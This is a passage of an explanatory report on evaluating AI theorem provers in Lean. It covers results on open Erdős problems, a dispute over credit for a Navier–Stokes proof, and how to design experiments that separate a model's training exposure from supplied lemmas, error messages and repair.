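FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that are open as far as anyone knows. Bloom chose them from 652 candidates, looking for problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Judging this in advance avoids the temptation to call a problem important only after a model has solved it. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

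GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Two against zero could easily be chance if one looks only at the totals, but Astra went on to solve both of its problems every time it tried them again. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
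|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and 63 conjectures remained unresolved.

Comparing repeated solutions to the same problem can help show whether a model recalled a proof. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three different arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. A model that had memorised one hidden proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, which could mean that they share a source or that the problem has just one natural argument.

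None of this guarantees that a proof goes far beyond known work. Problem 74 is about graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that their points can almost be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph might still need infinitely many colours, however close to bipartite its finite parts were. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the finite parts are close enough to bipartite. The argument is elementary, and experts have not yet worked out how much of it is new.

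The models had no internet access, but they could search an offline library of 476,000 pure mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In an earlier test on OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about number sequences, such a library made no difference to accuracy compared with a basic agent. Success on open problems may still depend on the literature, because the models had probably learned much of it in training, and many of the sequence conjectures may have little literature worth finding. The test measured only the benefit of adding papers to what a model already knows, and it did not use the 68 Erdős problems.

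Success rates also depend on how one counts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because the collection lists parts and variants separately. Four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on how to interpret the word "density", one was settled in two of its three parts, and one only in a variant. Because the search covered the whole collection, its results include the failures, which announcements of single solutions usually omit. But nobody had selected the statements for their interest, and Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

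Like a date-based split, this benchmark will become less useful as people publish proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute and the need for records

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A large number of agents found the proof, and it was checked in Lean. Liu notes a dispute over credit, and Live Science reported both sides that month under the headline *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster gave OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding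 two months could not have influenced its model.

The finished proof cannot settle this, because if its method matches Buckmaster and Alpöge's, one group may have influenced the other, or both may have started from the same published ideas. A search for earlier proofs would not help, because the work in question was unpublished. OpenAI could in principle train one model with the disputed prompts and one without, but that would not show whether a person had heard about the method and pointed the agents towards it.

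Dated records could resolve more of these questions. The agents' instructions and logs would show whether a person suggested the method or the agents found it themselves. Records of the training data would show whether it included customers' prompts, and up to what date. Reliably dated drafts would show what Buckmaster and Alpöge had at the time. An outside examiner could inspect these records without publishing them, but any unrecorded conversations would still be missing.

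There are other cases like this dispute. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, and Liu reports that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. Within days of the unit distance disproof in May, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker one. Whether it was independent depends on what the model had access to and when, which one could check in a dated log but not from the proof itself.

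Some forum members questioned almost immediately whether the AI had solved problem 728 alone, because they thought a person's mathematical observation had led to the final proof. Barreto explained that he had not supplied the observation, and Sothanaphan records that Tao also vouched that the AI had produced the proof autonomously. This testimony settled the matter. It concerned a few days' work by one operator, which is much easier to check than what thousands of agents and a whole company knew.

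## Experiments that attribute success to a source

A log can show how one proof came about. To measure how much a source contributes in general, an experimenter has to compare the prover's success rate with and without it. Testing sources in combination is better than testing them one at a time, because a remembered proof and a supplied lemma may help the prover in the same way.

### Six conditions at several budgets

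The experiment requires old theorems, whose proofs could have been in the model's training data, and new theorems, whose proofs could not have been because people wrote them after the training cutoff or kept them unpublished. The prover attempts every theorem with no added lemmas, with relevant lemmas, and with placebo lemmas (irrelevant ones of similar length and form). The experimenter repeats all six combinations of theorem group and lemma condition at several attempt limits, such as 1, 8 and 64.

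The prompts should differ only in the examples they contain. *ProofEvolve* used one template throughout its test of random and relevant examples. When there were no examples to show, the examples section stayed in the prompt and read "None available".

| Comparison | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Old minus new theorems, no lemmas | The value of exposure in training | Both groups would be equally hard for a prover that had seen neither |
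| Placebo lemmas minus no lemmas | The effect of a longer prompt | The placebos are truly irrelevant |
| Relevant minus placebo lemmas | The value of the lemmas' content | The lemmas differ only in relevance, and none settles the theorem at once |
| Value of lemma content on new theorems minus its value on old ones | How exposure changes the usefulness of lemmas | The search for lemmas works equally well for both groups |
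| Larger minus smaller budget | The value of more search | Nothing else about the attempts changes |

Published experiments cover only parts of this grid. *ProofEvolve* uses all three prompts, but the model may have seen any of its test theorems in training. Li and Zhang used unpublished theorems, with and without a library, but did not include a placebo. Nabi and colleagues compared several kinds of added context but did not include an irrelevant one.

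### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter tests a prover on 200 old and 200 new theorems, with eight attempts at each. These results are invented:

| Theorems | No lemmas | Placebo lemmas | Relevant lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| New | 40% | 41% | 58% |

Without lemmas, the prover does 20 points better on the old theorems. If the groups are equally hard, this is the value of exposure. Its 95% confidence interval is

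```
0.60 − 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 200)
= 0.20 ± 0.10
```

so exposure could be worth anything from about 10 to 30 points. The interval covers only the luck of which theorems ended up in the test. It doesn't allow for the new theorems being harder.

Placebo lemmas change the scores by at most one point, so a longer prompt alone makes little difference. Compared with placebos, relevant lemmas add 17 points on new theorems and 6 on old ones. The difference between these gains, 11 points, is the interaction between exposure and lemmas. The columns of the table show the same interaction, since the prover scores 19 points higher on old theorems than on new ones with placebo lemmas, but only 8 points higher with relevant lemmas.

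Memory and lemmas probably substitute for each other in part, since a prover that has memorised a proof has less need to be given its lemmas. Relevant lemmas also have less room to help on the old theorems, because with placebos the prover fails on 40% of them, compared with 59% of the new ones. But the net gain from relevant lemmas is 15% of the old failures and 29% of the new ones, so the difference in failure rates doesn't explain the whole interaction. The gain could also be smaller on the old theorems because the ones the prover still fails on are unusually hard.

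The lemmas therefore add 6 or 17 points, depending on what the prover has seen. The bottom row is the relevant one for using the prover on new mathematics.

The value of the lemmas also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If 512 attempts raised the scores on new theorems to 57% with placebos and 61% with relevant lemmas, that value would shrink from 17 percentage points to 4, because the lemmas would mostly be reducing the number of attempts needed to find a proof.

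### Whether the old and new theorems are equally hard

The estimate for exposure depends on this assumption more than on anything else. If the new theorems were 8 points harder for any prover, exposure would account for only 12 points. They could well be harder, since people tend to formalise the easier parts of a subject first.

One remedy is to measure difficulty with other models. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination, scores each test item by the share of a panel of reference models that answers it correctly. These models must predate the test or have checked training data. The experimenter then resamples the items so that both groups have the same distribution of difficulty. For Lean, the panel could consist of older provers, but these may be weak. If they all fail on two theorems, the panel can't show which is harder.

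The experimenter shouldn't use the tested prover's own results to match the groups. Some theorems look easy only because the prover proved them by luck, and it will do worse on them next time whether or not it has seen them. *CleanScore* (2026) shows how selecting questions by results can exaggerate the effect of a leak. In an experiment with school word problems, a model trained on leaked questions newly answered 25 of them correctly. Its accuracy on reworded versions of those 25 rose by 40 points, but a model that improves on one version of a question tends to improve on the other as well. A comparison that allowed for this left a gain of 15 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Comparing all the leaked questions with all the others is safer.

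A small difference between old and new items doesn't prove that exposure had no effect. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on periods it might have seen in training and 72.8% on later ones. The interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points. According to the study, this result doesn't set a limit on contamination, because the periods also differed in their numbers of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and because a model's stated cutoff doesn't show which documents it was trained on.

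### Comparing each theorem with itself

The two groups don't have to be equally hard for the comparisons between prompts, because the prover attempts the same theorems with every prompt. Using the same theorems also makes these comparisons more precise if the analysis matches results by theorem.

In the invented example, suppose the prover proves 40 new theorems only with relevant lemmas and 6 only with placebos, a net gain of 34 theorems, or 17 points. McNemar's test uses only these 46 theorems. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these theorems would be equally likely to be proved with either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 6 would occur less than once in a million experiments. Suppose the split for the old theorems is 20 to 8, a net gain of 12 theorems, or 6 points. A split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the prompts were equally good.

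With these splits, the interaction is 11 points, give or take 8. If the experimenter had used different theorems for each prompt, the margin would be 14 points, so the interaction could easily be zero.

Repeated runs on one theorem cannot replace testing more theorems. Li and Zhang made 300 runs, but on only five theorems. A bootstrap over problems estimates how far such a result might extend to other theorems by resampling whole theorems, each with all its runs, and recalculating the difference many times. An exact randomisation test reverses the sign of each theorem's difference in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. Five theorems give only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, however many runs there are.

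### What a matched budget has to include

Two conditions have matched budgets if each may use the same amount of resources, measured in a unit chosen before the experiment. The budget should include anything that only one condition needs, such as building a library. For example, LEGO-Prover outperformed its rival with some models when both had the same number of attempts, but was never clearly ahead at equal cost.

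Money is a convenient unit for comparing agents' budgets because agents make many kinds of call. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) compares four search tools, and a condition without one, on the 100 algebra problems of FATE-H, with Claude Code as the prover. Each condition had three runs and a limit of $1 per problem. The paper also reports actual spending, which could differ under an equal limit if one condition stopped early. A run of 100 problems cost about $90 to $98 depending on the condition, and $94 without a search tool.

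Often no single unit is clearly right. In that case it makes sense to report several, as a recent study of proof repair did.

### A controlled study of failed proofs and error messages

Many provers show the model its failed proof and Lean's error message and ask it to try again. If the next proof works, the reason could be the failed proof, the message or the extra attempt. Li and Li (2026) separated these effects in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model run with its written reasoning turned off, attempted 167 hard problems from the miniF2F test, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B attempted 137 of them.

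For each model and problem, Li and Li kept one failed proof fixed, varied the rest of the prompt, and sampled four new proofs from each version. One control replaced the failed proof with a failed proof of another theorem. Others replaced the error message with one from another problem, chosen either at random or to match the real message in type and length. These replacements serve the same purpose as placebo lemmas. The table shows the number of problems with at least one correct proof.

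| What the prompt adds to the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof (a fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| The same, with the model's failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
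| The same, with the failed proof and a random wrong message | 26 | 16 |
| The same, with the failed proof and a matched wrong message | 27 | 12 |
| The same, with the correct message only | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with a random wrong message only | 39 | 32 |
| The same, with a matched wrong message only | 47 | 32 |

Each model did much worse when the prompt included its own failed proof. Qwen's score was 9.0 points lower than with the notice alone (95% interval 2.4 to 15.6), and DeepSeek-Prover's was 15.3 points lower (9.5 to 21.9). A failed proof of another theorem did not have this effect, so the extra length and Lean code in the prompt can't explain the drop.

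The models often retrieved their own failed proof from the prompt and repeated it. Qwen copied it exactly, apart from comments and spacing, in 16.6% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt contained another theorem's failed proof instead, the models reproduced their own failed proof in only 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively.

Copying may not account for the whole loss, though. Fifty of Qwen's failed proofs were in the outdated syntax of Lean 3, which Lean 4 rejects. Showing Qwen these proofs reduced the number of problems solved from 21 to 8. On the other 117 problems, the number fell only from 12 to 10, although Qwen copied almost as often. (With so few successes to begin with, it could not fall much.)

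### When the error message helps

For Qwen, adding the correct error message to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. A matched wrong message raised it only to 27, so 13 of the 22 extra problems depended on the message belonging to the proof. Most of the benefit came from the Lean 3 proofs, where the correct message pointed to the outdated syntax. Without the failed proof in the prompt, correct messages were no better than wrong ones.

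Qwen solved 45 problems with fresh attempts and no error message, so the increase from 18 to 40 does not show that error messages are very useful. The failed proof had reduced the number of problems Qwen solved, and the message mostly offset that reduction.

The choice of baseline matters even among fresh attempts. The instruction alone led to 45 solved problems and the failure notice alone to 46, but the two together led to 33. When Li and Li put random words before the instruction instead, five different strings led to between 42 and 49 solved problems. A change in wording can therefore matter as much as the content under test, which is another reason to keep the template fixed.

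### Outdated lemma names as a trace of training

DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from error messages, perhaps because it had learned an older version of Mathlib. On 18 problems, the error in its failed proof was an unknown name. All 18 names were valid in the 2024 version of the library, but Mathlib's contributors had since changed them. For example, `add_right_neg` is now `add_neg_cancel`. The error message does not include the new name.

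DeepSeek-Prover must have learned these outdated names in training, because the current library doesn't contain them. It still used the outdated name in 52.8% of its attempts at those problems when the prompt included neither the failed proof nor the message, and in 54.2% when the prompt included only the message.

A model could also guess such a name, because Mathlib's names follow conventions. In DeepSeek-Prover's failed attempts, Li and Li counted 1,089 errors about names that were valid in 2024 and 20 about names that neither version of the library contains. Guessing would probably have produced far more than 20 nonexistent names. For Qwen, the figures were 1,269 and 1,135, so many of its names may well have been guesses.

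Outdated names in a model's proofs show that it has memorised parts of the library and indicate roughly how old the version it was trained on was. They don't show that it has memorised the proof of any particular theorem. They can also distort a comparison of old and new theorems, so the experimenter would ideally test both groups on the same version of the library and count failures caused by renamed lemmas separately.

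### Repair against fresh attempts at equal cost

Li and Li also let the models repair their proofs repeatedly, with up to 64 attempts per run and ten runs on each of 11 problems. Each prompt contained the most recent failures, typically about seven for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. Li and Li estimated the success rate of fresh attempts from 640 independent attempts at each problem.

With 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded 62.8% of the time when it started afresh, 44.5% when it was given its failed proofs and their error messages, and 22.7% when it was given only the failed proofs. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded 75.3% of the time when it started afresh and 24.5% when it was given failed proofs, with or without the error messages.

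Comparing repair with fresh attempts at an equal number of attempts favours repair, because repair prompts are much longer. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. The table gives the difference between repair with error messages and fresh attempts under three kinds of budget, in percentage points, with 95% bootstrap intervals over problems.

| Budget | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
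|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts | −18.3 (−41.8 to 5.3) | −50.7 (−66.4 to −34.5) |
| 200,000 tokens, read and written | −25.9 (−50.4 to −2.4) | −73.5 (−89.8 to −53.5) |
| Written tokens only (20,000 for Qwen, 5,000 for DeepSeek-Prover) | −0.4 (−19.2 to 17.7) | −28.2 (−43.0 to −15.2) |

Repair was not better under any of them, and it was clearly worse for DeepSeek-Prover. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because with only 11 problems the intervals are wide. At 200,000 tokens, the bootstrap interval excludes zero, but an exact randomisation test gives p = 0.066.

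These results apply to two fairly small models, a set of hard problems and prompts filled with raw failures. An agent might still benefit from Lean's feedback if it can look up the new name of a lemma or keep only the useful part of a failed proof.

### A study in which repair helped

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Fix, Not Just Resample*. They used ReProver, the stepwise prover that Yang and colleagues introduced. When Lean rejected a tactic, a second model received the proof state, the tactic and the error message, and suggested a replacement. The second model has four billion parameters and was trained specifically to repair proofs.

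Deng and colleagues tested the system on 1,990 theorems from the LeanDojo collection, with a limit of ten minutes per theorem. These are the results with no repair and with at most one repair per rejected tactic:

| Tactics proposed per state | Proved without repair | Average time | Proved with one repair | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 30 s | 9.0% | 30 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 55 s | 23.8% | 84 s |
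| 5 | 29.9% | 116 s | 33.5% | 192 s |
| 8 | 34.8% | 201 s | 38.7% | 367 s |

Further repairs added little. The largest net gain was 82 theorems, with five tactics and up to three repairs, where the system proved 83 theorems it had missed without repair and failed on one it had previously proved. Even with one repair, McNemar's test gives p-values below 10⁻¹¹ in every row, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. On 98 problems from Lean Workbook, two repairs raised the number proved from 21 to 42.

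The most important difference between the two studies is the baseline. Li and Li compared repair with fresh random attempts, which can produce a new proof each time. ReProver chose its tactics by beam search, which always returns the same tactics for the same proof state, so running it again would change nothing. The search can also run out of tactics to try before the time limit. The average times imply that, with eight tactics and no repair, nearly half of the failed searches, or more, stopped before the ten-minute limit. A baseline that sampled at random could have used the remaining time.

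The other way to use more time is to propose more tactics per state. Five tactics with one repair proved 33.5% of the theorems in an average of 192 seconds, while eight tactics without repair proved 34.8% in 201 seconds. At about equal average time, then, more tactics were about as good as repair. Deng and colleagues argue that average times are misleading because a few very long searches dominate them, so they prefer to give every theorem the same time limit. With a ten-minute limit, adding one repair to the eight-tactic search proved 2.8 percentage points more of the theorems. This is a fair comparison of two versions of the same search, but it doesn't show that repair beats a search with, say, 16 tactics, which they did not test.

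The studies also differed in what they repaired. Li and Li put a whole failed proof back into the prompt, where the model could copy it. Deng and colleagues replaced one rejected tactic and kept the steps that Lean had already accepted. Their repairs mostly fixed small mistakes. One repair attempt turned 14.6% of tactics that had made no progress into valid steps, but only 1.8% of tactics with a type mismatch, which often need a different approach.

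Their system also gained a second, larger model, which might have suggested good tactics from its own knowledge without seeing any error message. Giving this model the error message from a different tactic, as Li and Li did with whole proofs, would show how much the message contributes. Letting it propose tactics from the beginning would measure how much of the improvement comes simply from adding another model.

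The two results are compatible because a specialised repair model can add to a deterministic search even if showing a model its own failed proofs works less well than having it start again.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

An experiment with six conditions and several budgets has many chances to produce a false positive. Fifteen independent comparisons (five at each of three budgets) have a 54% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if none of the effects is real. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand which comparison and budget matter most, and how many theorems to test.

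For most of their repeated-repair experiments, Li and Li wrote dated documents before the runs that named the main comparison as repair with error messages against fresh attempts, at 64 attempts. They also planned six comparisons for the single-repair experiment with Qwen. One measured the harm from showing the failed proof, and its p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.055 after correction for the six comparisons. The Lean 3 finding came from a group of problems that they picked out afterwards, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

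A plan can also include a check that the experiment worked. For one *CleanScore* experiment, the plan required that leaking questions to a model raise its score on them by at least 5 points more than on other questions. The difference was −22 points. The model had not learned the leaked answers, so a low contamination estimate would not have shown that contamination was low.

Checking errors can also favour one condition. Li and Li found that their checker had accepted 224 unfinished proofs containing a hidden `sorry`, 217 of them from conditions that did not show the model a failed proof. If uncorrected, these errors would have made fresh attempts look better than they were.

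### What outsiders can establish, and what only developers can

Researchers who know nothing about a model's training data can still measure the effects of adding lemmas or failed proofs to the prompt and of allowing more attempts, because they control both. They can also rule out recall of a particular proof by testing the model on theorems whose proofs are unpublished.

Studies that don't retrain a model have to compare old theorems with new ones, so they measure the effect of exposure less directly than retraining experiments do. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that its analyses of overlap between tests and training data, which involved no retraining, show only correlations. The effect of exposure may also depend on a model's size, so results from a small model might not hold for a large one.

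A developer can choose at random which theorems a model trains on. The cleanest way is to train two copies of the model on opposite halves of a test, as Bisharat and colleagues did with Gemma, because the halves then don't need to be equally hard. Comparing the copies estimates counterfactual memorisation for a whole group of theorems at once. *LeakScale* (2026) applies the method to tasks whose answers depend on private associations that a model can't work out. Exposure still affected the scores after the researchers changed both the wording and the structure of the tasks.

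Even so, such an experiment measures exposure added at the end of training, which may not have the same effect as a web page that happened to appear much earlier in training. *LeakScale* also trained only one model for each half in each setting, so its intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

Only developers who train a model from scratch can try to keep a proof out of its training data entirely. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes an experiment that starts from a small public model and continues its training with or without 200 questions from a reading test, for the same number of steps. The original model might already have seen the questions, so the comparison shows only the effect of the additional exposure. The same would be true of a Lean prover built on Qwen.

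An outsider and a developer could run the experiment together. The outsider would write new theorems and proofs, give the developer a random half to include in the next model's training data, and keep the other half private. Testing the finished model on both halves would measure the effect of exposure without revealing anything else about the training data. The developer would not see the private half, so it could not prepare the model for those theorems.
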